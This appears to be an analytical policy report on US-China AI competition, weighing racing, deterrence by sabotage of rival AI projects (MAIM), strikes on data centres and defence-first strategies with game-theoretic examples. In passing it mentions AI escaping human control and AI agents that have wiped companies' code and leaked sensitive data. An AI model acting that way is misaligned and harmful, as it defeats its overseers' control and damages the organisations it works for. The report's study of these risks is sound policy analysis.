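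Aschenbrenner would use the lead to end the race. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against spreading the technology. He hopes this would prevent a last-ditch Chinese attack on the American project. But China would have the least power to enforce the deal at that point. In the two-state model, the declining state attacks because of what it expects to happen after its rival wins, so a promise it can't enforce doesn't change its decision. Washington would need guarantees like those Patell and Guest discuss long before victory was certain.

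Anthropic's *2028* (2026) proposes a milder version of the strategy. The company wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in the most advanced AI. They would tighten export controls on chips, stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American models, and speed up the use of AI in democracies. Anthropic doesn't propose attacking anyone. It also rejects the idea of a finish line, because it expects a continuing contest that neither side wins for good.

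Anthropic thinks such a lead is achievable because China is short of computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The shortage is real, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy because it competes with the companies whose chip supplies it wants to restrict.

It is more doubtful that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead, as Anthropic claims. The Soviet Union refused a freeze on missiles in 1964, when it had far fewer than the United States, and agreed to limits in 1972, after it had caught up. A country that is behind may suspect that any agreement is meant to keep it there.

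Anthropic's plan could also alarm Chinese planners who don't believe in a finish line. The company expects a lead in AI to produce a widening lead in other military technology. If AI made research ten times faster, two years of research would produce about twenty years of ordinary progress. The plan would probably make China's decline more gradual than a crash programme would. In the two-state model, a gradual decline can stay peaceful only if the rising state compensates its rival along the way, and withholding chips does the opposite.

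### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the racers' main assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. If the United States would find a Chinese lead intolerable, then China must find an American lead intolerable for the same reason, and may go to war to prevent it.

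They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not know how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the assumption that governments understand it. The American project might stay secret, but it would need too many chips and too much electricity to hide. Or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves, in which case the race is close and the United States could lose.

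This leaves a gap, because the American government might understand superintelligence before the Chinese government does. The evidence that AGI is not Beijing's guiding aim makes this plausible. But if China isn't racing, the United States has much less reason to hurry, and a new Manhattan Project would probably prompt China to start.

Nuclear weapons might not deter China from attacking the United States. Katzke and Futerman argue that Chinese leaders might expect a limited attack, by hackers or with conventional missiles, to stay limited, since Washington would also want to avoid nuclear war. In ordinary times that would be a reckless gamble, and Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely suggests most leaders would not take it. But leaders who thought the alternative was permanent subjection might take it.

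Even a country that won the race without a war could lose control of its AI. If it kept control, it could still lose its democracy, because the people in charge of a system that can defeat foreign armies could probably also overpower courts and voters at home. Katzke and Futerman treat war, loss of control and concentrated power as successive barriers to a worthwhile victory. If the United States had a 90 per cent chance of getting past the first and an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of the others, it would have only a 58 per cent chance of getting past all three.

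Whether these dangers should stop a government from racing depends on how much it values winning alone compared with nobody racing. The table gives one state's payoffs in a simple example.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 5 if winning alone is safe, 3 if it is dangerous | 1 |

If winning alone is worth 5, a state does better to race whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race even though both would prefer that neither did. If winning alone is worth only 3, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better.

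Racers and their critics can therefore agree about China and still disagree about policy. Someone who trusts American engineers to control a superintelligence and American institutions to survive it will put winning alone at 5. Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control seriously but thinks a large lead would give engineers time to deal with it.

In a trust dilemma, inspections could give each side the confidence to hold back. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That may have been a reasonable guess in 2024, but the most advanced models are now commercial products with military uses, which is much closer to Vaynman and Volpe's pessimistic description of AI.

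### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang also expect governments to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a response to critics. A state with sole access to superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Other states couldn't trust it to hold back, but they could stop the project while it was under way, because advanced AI is easy to sabotage and slow to protect. A government that expected this would have little to gain from a bid for dominance.

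The claim that AI projects are easier to sabotage than to defend is based on their physical needs and weak security. Their chips cost billions of dollars and depend on a fragile supply chain. Their data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and fixing it would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

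States would begin with mild measures and move to more severe ones only if the rival carried on. These measures range from spying, through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, to military strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain this scale to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a warning for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

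MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a proposal. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats it as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors say it already describes the situation, and they recommend policies to make it more stable. The forecast could be right even if the recommendations are wrong, because governments might well sabotage each other's projects without ever agreeing on when to stop.

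Root gives a theoretical version of that outcome, using a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. He finds that both countries choose to carry out sabotage, not just threaten it, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states from pursuing AI projects. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly argues that sabotage would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

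Some algebra shows how serious this is. Let V be what a state would gain by completing its project, s what it would lose from sabotage on top of the project itself, and p the chance that the sabotage succeeds. Giving up is worth 0. The state carries on if (1 − p)V − ps is greater than 0, which means

p < V/(V + s).

If V is 100 and s is 5, the state carries on unless sabotage is at least 95 per cent likely to succeed. Nuclear retaliation is a much stronger threat because s is enormous. If s were 1,000, a 10 per cent chance of retaliation would be enough to deter the state.

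Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival from pursuing superintelligence. The threat could apply only to the most dangerous methods, which would push the rival towards safer ones. If a slower approach were worth 70 to the rival and nobody would sabotage it, the rival would prefer it once the chance of successful sabotage against the faster one was above 29 per cent. This is a good reply, because a threat far too weak to stop a project might still change how a state runs it. But the rival must believe that it will be left alone if it slows down, and the other side must be able to see that it has done so.

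Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. This has two problems as a red line. First, Abecassis argues that the process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years. Second, companies are handing research over to AI gradually. AI agents already do a large part of the engineering, and an outsider could hardly tell when the human share had fallen from 10 per cent to nothing.

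Hendrycks and Khoja think red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. However, both the attacker and the victim know when a power grid is under attack. A company that automates its own research isn't attacking anyone, and may not know when it has crossed a red line.

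Poor intelligence makes this worse. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has begun fully automated research. Spies would notice 90 per cent of the time if it had, and would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Only about a third of alarms would then be correct, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had not begun such research.

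Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such mistakes could happen but blame the race to superintelligence, since frightened governments would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. Their point about fear is reasonable, but a government that has publicly promised to act, and whose agencies have attacks ready, may find it harder to ignore an uncertain warning. Starting with mild measures helps because mistaken spying does much less damage than a mistaken missile strike.

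Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. If a developer spreads its work over ten similar data centres and a rival disables seven, a training run that would have taken 90 days takes 300. The saboteur has gained seven months, and the developer will probably protect the remaining sites better. Stopping the project for good might take repeated attacks, and each would risk spreading the conflict. A power station that supplies a data centre might also supply a military base, so the victim could mistake an attack on it for the start of a larger one.

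Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether governments would have enough reason to take these risks. They point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so it isn't obvious that either could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. That is possible, but the threat would then have to work against the kind of project that moves fastest and is hardest to observe.

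### The dispute over the Cold War analogy

The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower deterred the other by being able to survive a nuclear first strike and retaliate. A government that received an uncertain warning could therefore wait. MAIM instead depends on governments always being able to carry out a first strike, and one that waits may lose its chance because a completed superintelligence could protect itself and its owner.

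Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM differs from MAD. They describe MAD as retaliation and MAIM as pre-emption, though this report would call such sabotage preventive. They argue that MAIM shouldn't be judged by the standards of nuclear deterrence. For example, Wildeford and Delaney object that a victim may not know who sabotaged it, but a developer that expects sabotage can be deterred without knowing whom to blame.

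The ABM Treaty, which left the superpowers' cities almost undefended, is a better parallel. Under MAIM, states would also leave their data centres vulnerable, so that none could expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The parallel breaks down because a city is valuable but doesn't threaten anyone. Nobody wanted to destroy Moscow to stop it from becoming more powerful. A data centre is also a threat, like a missile silo, so a rival may want to destroy it even if its owner has not broken any agreement.

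The means of sabotage are also less reliable than missiles. A superpower could test one missile and still have hundreds ready to launch, but if a government proves that it can get into a rival's network, the rival will look for the way in and close it. Even access that is kept secret is lost over time. If defenders find and remove a tenth of an intruder's access points each month, only 28 per cent are left after a year, and AI that finds software flaws will make these losses faster. A government in a crisis might attack mainly because it expected to lose the ability to do so soon.

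Hendrycks and Khoja cite American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. This supports MAIM up to a point, since Iran didn't start a war over it. But Iran installed thousands more centrifuges in the following years, the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in 2025, and they were at war with Iran less than six months after the essay appeared. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons to deter such attacks, so the United States would have much less freedom to keep escalating if milder sabotage failed.

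### Why hardening and sabotage conflict

A defence-first strategy that protects AI projects would destroy the basis of MAIM, because rivals cannot credibly threaten to sabotage a project that no attack can stop. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and advise states not to harden AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They fear that a race between secret, heavily protected projects would lead to panic. They give Russia as an example of a country that might prefer preventive war if it expected to lose and could neither sabotage the leader nor steal its models.

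MAIM's supporters think vulnerability makes war less likely by keeping a lesser form of attack available, while defence-first strategists think it makes attack too tempting. Mazarr takes the second view, preferring resilience to threats of sabotage. Each side could be right about a different rival. If a government would go to war once sabotage became impossible, it is safer to leave sabotage possible. Protecting data centres makes more sense against a government that would never go to war over AI but would readily disable a poorly protected one.

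This conflict arises mostly over the defence of data centres, chips and the companies that use them. Other defences, such as better submarines, hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack and stockpiles of masks, leave a rival's AI project as easy to sabotage as before. If they make a government confident that it could survive its rival's success, they also give it less reason to sabotage the project.

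A state could try to protect against some attackers and not others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want companies to keep out terrorists and criminals but think it less important to keep out a superpower. For example, a developer might guard its models closely against theft but leave its power supply exposed. Such selective protection is easier with buildings than with software. A company that finds a flaw in its own network can't fix it for criminals and leave it open for Chinese intelligence, and AI will soon make criminals more capable.

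Both sides would also have to stay vulnerable. The leading state has more to lose from sabotage, so it has more reason to harden its own projects while keeping the ability to attack its rival's. The Manhattan Project that Aschenbrenner wants would do this, since he considers strong security essential to keeping a lead. To Beijing, this hardening would look like preparation for a bid for dominance, which under MAIM's logic would be a reason to act early.

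### Military strikes on data centres

The Intercept (2026) reports that private data centres came under deliberate military attack for the first time in March 2026, when Iran sent drones against Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks caused fires, damaged buildings and disrupted power. They confirm that data centres are easy to hit, but are weaker evidence of whether a government would attack one in peacetime, because Iran was already under American and Israeli bombardment.

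Later that year, on 27 August, CNAS published a study of AGI by Jacob Stokes, who had been a national security official under President Obama. Several news outlets reported that he wanted to bomb data centres in China. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) presents bombing as his advice, and *Irrer Vorschlag* (WinFuture, 2026), a German article, also reports that he proposed targeted strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) more cautiously describes a call for drills that cover options up to and including strikes.

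None of the nine recommendations in the CNAS study calls for an attack. One is for the government to hold a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is for it to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and a third is for diplomatic channels with allies and with China. Wilkins also writes that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, but the study only examines what would happen if AGI arrived, without judging whether it will.

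The headlines had some basis, since Stokes does include strikes on data centres among the measures the government should consider, even before China has completed an AGI. According to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, he calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event on 3 September, he urged the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

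That is reasonable to ask before a crisis, since officials who had never studied the question might overestimate what a strike could achieve. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, replied that it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future. He was criticising the attack itself, and an exercise might well also find that it would be reckless.

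The strongest argument against a strike comes from Stokes's own analysis for CNAS. It finds that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If that takes years, a country that came second would have time to catch up or adapt, and by striking it would start a war to prevent a danger that might never arrive. A strike makes sense only if the first AGI leads very quickly to a decisive strategic advantage, and in that case the other side might be too late to stop it.

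Talking about strikes can do harm even if nobody orders one. Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) told Chinese readers that an American think tank had proposed attacking China's data centres, and accused the think tank of using an imaginary technology to justify an attack on civilian infrastructure. Chinese planners can read the original study, but they must also consider that American officials might be discussing harsher plans in private. They could respond by hiding or hardening their data centres, which would make Chinese AI harder to monitor.

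Stealing the technology would be less dangerous than bombing it, because theft leaves the leader's project intact and so gives the leader less reason to retaliate. In the two-state model, a good defence restores the declining state's chance of winning later, which keeps it at peace, and a stolen AI model might do the same. But Stokes notes that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies organised themselves to steal technology, and a stolen AI model is of limited use without enough chips to run it. Theft would also give the leader a reason to move faster, because it could expect to lose any advantage soon after gaining it.

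## Proposals that put defence first

A government that decides not to outrun, sabotage or bomb its rival still has to prepare for that rival to have transformative AI. Of the four main proposals for what it should build instead, two come from RAND researchers, one from Eric Drexler, the engineer behind the idea of active shields, and one from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. They would protect different people, and each relies most on a different premise of the case for defence.

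### Riding out the arrival of AGI

In Cold War jargon, a country could "ride out" a nuclear attack if it could absorb it and retaliate afterwards, so it didn't have to launch its missiles at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller propose a similar approach to AGI for the United States, which they call AGI Rideout. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to AI-enabled weapons that an adversary might use for aggression. Their priorities are to avoid disaster, whatever course AI takes, and to leave future leaders as many options as possible.

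An anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes the measures in more detail. They include hardening and dispersing facilities, keeping spare capacity and protecting key staff. A new National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad, and a Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up work on countermeasures.

If China began testing underwater drones that could follow American submarines, the intelligence centre would notice, and the response agency would try to have decoys ready before China had enough drones to threaten the submarines. China would then have spent a great deal without becoming able to disarm the United States. It would also have little to gain from attacking American data centres if their work could continue elsewhere.

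The strategy could also make an American attack less likely, because a US government that expected to survive a Chinese AGI would have less reason to bomb the laboratory building it. But Rideout does little to reduce China's fear of an American AGI, because it protects only the United States. It therefore relies most on premise 2, that strong defence weakens the motive for a first strike, and mainly on the version in which a frightened rival holds back because an attack would fail. China could reduce its fear by copying the strategy, but the United States cannot control whether it does.

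The blog post also accuses Frelinger and Mueller of a contradiction. They reject threats of sabotage partly because no government can reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they expect an intelligence centre to spot dangerous new uses of AI in time. This objection is weaker than it looks, because some uses of AI are easier to detect than progress towards AGI. A new kind of drone needs factories and sea trials, which spies and satellites can observe, while a better training method may exist only on a company's computers. The objection is stronger for cyber weapons, which may leave no trace until someone uses them.

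Spotting a weapon is only useful if the response is quick. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a study from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that existing American defence programmes can adapt fast enough. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade.

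AI makes it cheaper to look for ways round a defence. In an example from Generous and colleagues, six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, together produce one promising idea for breaking a code each year, at a cost of about $1.4 million. AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. Even if each of its ideas were a million times less likely to work, AI would cost less on average per successful idea. This applies only to problems whose answers are easy to check, but Generous and colleagues think that finding ways to detect submarines may be one of them.

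They conclude that it is safer to prepare many different ways to retaliate than to keep repairing one. For example, the United States could revive weapons it developed but chose not to deploy. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. They also want national laboratories to use AI on a large scale to find out what threats it can create. That would help a response agency prepare, but a Chinese official would struggle to tell it apart from a search for new weapons.

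Cost is another difficulty. According to the blog post, Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout relatively cheap, but spare capacity and dispersal could slow American companies during a close race. A company that kept a fifth of its chips idle as spares would lose a fifth of its computing power. Spreading working chips over more sites would waste less but would slow some training runs. Companies are unlikely to pay for much of this voluntarily, since the whole country would share the benefit.

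RAND has also published a more competitive strategy, "Freedom of Action", which aims to preserve America's ability to secure a geopolitical advantage as well as humanity's survival (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). It shares Rideout's interest in keeping options open and includes tools for verifying possible agreements. But a rival that reads about both strategies has reason to wonder which one Washington will follow.

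### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Its benefits would then take years to appear, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make products. If he is right, no country will suddenly gain absolute dominance. In the two-state model, a slow decline in power can stay peaceful where a sudden one leads to war, so the motive for a first strike would be fairly weak even before anyone built better defences.

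Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements, the first of which is restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr also wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. Patell and Guest suggest supporting this by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a company wants its AI to behave, though training doesn't always make a model follow its specification. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

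The second element is better intelligence. The government would try to learn how far China has got, which abilities are advancing fastest, and who is responsible for an attack. The third is continued investment in AI, so that the United States never falls decisively behind. If both countries managed this, neither would have much of a lead. Patell and Guest leave open whether deliberately preserving such a balance would prevent war with fewer drawbacks than promises of restraint.

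Mazarr considers the fourth element, resilience, the most important. It includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, but also much better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, public training and plans for running essential services when some of their equipment fails. The United States would also preserve many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with an attack that superintelligence made possible.

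Some of these elements conflict when both sides adopt them. If China hides its AI facilities, as Mazarr recommends for the United States, American intelligence will know less about them and may overestimate what China has built.

The larger question is whether AI will arrive as gradually as Mazarr expects. Rendall and colleagues agree that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt, but they also take seriously the possibility that it gives one state a decisive advantage. AI has already brought sudden jumps in particular fields. Generous and colleagues point out that between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI program AlphaFold achieved in 2020.

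This is awkward for Mazarr because he names biology as one of the fields too complex for very intelligent AI to produce straightforward gains. He could reply that predicting a protein's shape is only one step towards a new drug, and that most of the later steps are still slow. That is reasonable for medicine, but in some military fields there are fewer steps between a discovery and its use, and a new method for breaking codes, for example, could be useful the same day.

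Uneven progress can be dangerous too. If AI improved slowly at everything except finding submarines, the average pace would be gradual, but a country that relied on submarines could lose its deterrent. If such a breakthrough had a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one within ten years would be about 40 per cent. So if Mazarr's forecast is wrong, keeping several ways to retaliate is probably the most important part of his strategy.

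Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change his conclusions, and that leaders might act on a belief in one even if it didn't exist. He thinks his strategy has "shock absorbers" for such moments. But these would take years to build, so Resilient Equilibrium depends most on premise 5, that the period of building is safe.

He is more worried about a series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists with a new pathogen or AI that escapes control. The hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face looks like an early example. Resilience would help against these dangers even if China and the United States never came close to war.

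However, the task is getting harder as companies put AI into the systems that need protection. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. For instance, an electricity company that lets AI balance supply and demand may need to keep enough trained staff to do the job without it, even though they would seem like an unnecessary expense in any year without an emergency.

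### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Governments might pay for this more willingly if it also helped them compete, and Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that it would. He borrows the idea that countries are running five races at once: to develop AGI, to use AI for military power, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global market for it, and to manage its largest risks. The race to reach AGI first is short, but the benefits of using AGI accumulate over a much longer period.

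Accidents will reduce those benefits. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. Nobody can foresee every way that small faults will combine, and there may be no time to correct them once they do. AI agents have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. In a survey of companies using AI, only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

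A country that gets advanced AI second could therefore do better in the long run. Suppose country A gets it two years before country B, and each then gains 100 a year from it. A loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse, but B is more resilient and loses only 20. A is 120 ahead when B starts. B then closes the gap by 20 a year, so it catches up after six years and moves ahead.

If leaders believed this, losing the sprint would frighten them less. Jackson thinks even a modest advantage in resilience could be enough, and that it matters more when failures are severe and spread easily. Jackson also describes measures for individuals, companies and national governments. But the example assumes that B is free to continue the marathon. If A can disarm B within two years, B's smaller losses from accidents won't save it. Jackson's argument therefore supports investing in resilience when AI brings wealth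 gradually, but does little to reassure a government that fears a decisive strategic advantage.

### Drexler's late pivot

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler wants governments to prepare for a late "pivot", because he thinks it would be unrealistic to ask them to stop competing now. Once AI could design and build almost anything quickly, rivals would jointly deploy defences on an enormous scale, and each side could verify that the other's systems were defensive. The rivals would remain independent, and neither could overpower the other.

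He thinks it is misleading to say that a technology favours defence, because this assumes that both sides build about as much for defence as for attack. Suppose an interceptor has an even chance of stopping a missile. With one interceptor for each of 1,000 missiles, about 500 would get through. With ten equally good interceptors for each missile, and if their failures were independent, only about one would get through.

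But factories that could build 10,000 interceptors could probably build missiles too. If the rival secretly built 10,000 missiles, 5,000 would get through. The defences would be reliable only if each country could check that the other wasn't building the means to overwhelm them. Drexler's plan therefore depends most on premise 4, that rivals can recognise a defence as a defence. He hopes to make this possible through "structured transparency", which lets inspectors confirm particular facts about weapons without seeing everything else.

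In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler predicts the order in which the abilities needed for defence will arrive. Software with mathematical proofs of its security comes first, followed by monitoring systems that depend on such software. Next come huge manufacturing capacity and the ability to deploy new designs quickly. Mass deployment of verified defences comes last, because it depends on all the others.

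States could plausibly mass-produce new weapons before they had defences against them, which is worrying. Drexler accepts that an offensive arms race may come first, but he sees some benefit in this, since the factories and experts could later switch to defence. However, the transition might take only months, so governments would have little time to negotiate which forces each side adds or removes first. RAND's studies of missile defence found that this order matters a great deal.

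### The payoffs for defence and domination

Drexler illustrates the choice between joint defence and domination with a table of payoffs in *Coercive Cooperation*.

| | Rival cooperates on defence | Rival tries to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates on defence** | 95 for each | −100 for the state, 100 for the rival |
| **State tries to dominate** | 100 for the state, −100 for the rival | Uncertain for both, with 100 or −100 possible |

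Taken literally, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 100 instead of 95 by dominating a cooperative rival. If the rival is trying to dominate, even a small chance of winning is better than a certain loss of 100. Both would therefore try to dominate, much as both countries choose sabotage in Root's one-off game.

The dilemma disappears if a state can't be sure of winning. Let p be the probability that a bid to dominate a cooperating rival succeeds, and suppose that the state loses 100 if it fails. The bid is worth

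100p − 100(1 − p).

This is more than 95 only if p is above 0.975. Drexler doubts that any government could justifiably be that confident, because it can't know what its rival has invented or stolen. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

So a state should cooperate if it trusts its rival to do the same. But if the rival tries to dominate instead, the cooperating state loses 100. This loss is oddly large for a table meant to support strong defences, because if a bid for domination can fail, the defending state must sometimes survive it.

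Suppose, then, that a state keeps 60 when its defences defeat such a bid, and that two states trying to dominate each other have an even chance, for an average payoff of 0. Let t be the probability that the rival cooperates. Cooperation is the better choice if

95t + (60 − 160p)(1 − t) > (200p − 100)t.

| Chance that a bid to dominate a defended rival succeeds | How likely the rival must be to cooperate |
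|---|---|
| 97.5% | Certain |
| 90% | More than 85% |
| 50% | More than 17% |
| 20% | It doesn't matter |

Better defences can therefore make up for a lack of trust. At the start, when defences are weak, a state needs excellent verification before it can safely cooperate. Once better defences reduce the chance that a bid for domination succeeds to below 37.5 per cent, cooperation is the better choice even if the rival is certainly hostile.

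The result also depends on what happens to a state whose bid for dominance fails. If it kept 60 instead of losing 100, trying to dominate a cooperative rival would be worthwhile whenever p was above 87.5 per cent. With p at 50 per cent, a state would need to be more than 57 per cent sure of its rival's cooperation before cooperating itself, up from 17 per cent. Purely defensive weapons can stop an aggressor without making it suffer, so defenders may still want some ability to retaliate.

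Drexler acknowledges that his numbers measure material welfare and may undervalue motives such as "reclaiming sacred national soil". If a government valued domination at 150, it would need only a 78 per cent chance of success to prefer it. Disputes such as the one over Taiwan could make cooperation harder than the table suggests, even if AI made everyone rich.

To overcome distrust and bureaucratic habit, Drexler would put pressure on a reluctant rival. He uses Schelling's distinction between a threat, which promises a punishment, and a warning, which describes what is likely to happen anyway. Washington could warn Beijing that an unlimited arms race might destroy both countries. Drexler thinks that if Beijing understood that joint defence was feasible and still refused it, this would suggest hostile intentions, and Washington would naturally strengthen its forces. But Beijing might refuse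 because it didn't believe inspectors could detect cheating. If Washington mistook this doubt for hostility and armed in response, it would worsen the race.

There is good reason to doubt that joint defence is feasible, because Drexler asserts it more than he shows it. He writes that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." His example is an engineered pandemic, which AI might prevent by monitoring gene synthesis worldwide. However, every country would first have to agree to the monitoring. Drexler recognises that such surveillance suggests a dystopia, and hopes that limits on what the monitors reveal would help. An attacker with advanced AI could also try to thwart the defences.

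A convincing case would need at least one detailed design, including its cost, how it might fail and what inspectors would check. Drexler wants design studies of this kind to begin now. They would be useful even if they showed that joint defence could protect software and hospitals but not cities.

### Differential technology development and defensive acceleration

Drexler's plan needs an agreement between governments, but companies, charities and individual countries can build many kinds of defence without one. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. For example, he thought defences against harmful nanotechnology should be in place before many countries could build it.

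Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They recommend advancing technologies that make another technology safer, limit the damage it can do, or replace it with something less risky. For an AI model that knows a lot about viruses, examples might be training it to refuse dangerous requests, installing air filters in public buildings, and building a narrower model that can help with vaccines but not with weapons.

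Buterin proposed a more decentralised version, "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as secure software, better ventilation and tools for judging whether information is true. He fears that a central authority with the power to keep everyone safe might abuse that power.

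The essay series *Intelligence Curse* similarly argues for hardening the world against AI catastrophes, partly because this would remove the security threats that lead people to demand more central control. If a city can cope with a cyberattack, for example, its citizens have less reason to accept a government monopoly on advanced AI.

Some of this work has produced working systems. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws, of which the competing systems found 54 and patched 43. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, and the finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software. Rewarding repairs as well as discoveries was a good choice, since patching is now the slower step.

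Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. In biology, the Nucleic Acid Observatory looks for unknown pathogens in American sewage, Buterin's Balvi fund has supported research on vaccines and clean indoor air, and OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme explicitly aims at defensive acceleration. These projects are useful, but their budgets are tiny compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable.

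Defensive acceleration depends most on premise 3, that people can steer AI to make defence strong. It mostly protects civilians from criminals, terrorists and accidents, so it reduces the danger of a first strike only indirectly, by giving governments more time to identify an attacker. If developers publish a defence, people in China can use it too, which makes defensive acceleration less one-sided than Rideout.

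Critics have objected to a "naive" form of defensive acceleration that assumes a single balance between attack and defence. Suppose that each dollar of American defence cancels out three dollars of Chinese attacking forces, but that China needs four dollars of defence to cancel out each dollar of American attacking forces. America is well defended, yet it still does better by spending on attack, because each dollar costs China four dollars instead of three. China also does better by spending on attack, since each dollar costs America about 33 cents, compared with 25 cents for a dollar of defence.

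Both countries' incentives would change if a dollar of American defence cancelled out more than four dollars of Chinese attacking forces, or if China could offset a dollar of American attacking forces for less than three dollars. A programme that improved only American defences, for example so that a dollar cancelled out three dollars of Chinese attacking forces instead of two, would leave both countries investing in attack.

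A defence can also help its owner attack others. One reason for a state not to use a pathogen as a weapon is the fear that it will infect the state's own people. If cheap vaccines and good ventilation removed that fear, an aggressor might be more willing to release a disease in a country without them. This danger is a reason to spread such defences as widely as possible rather than forgo them.

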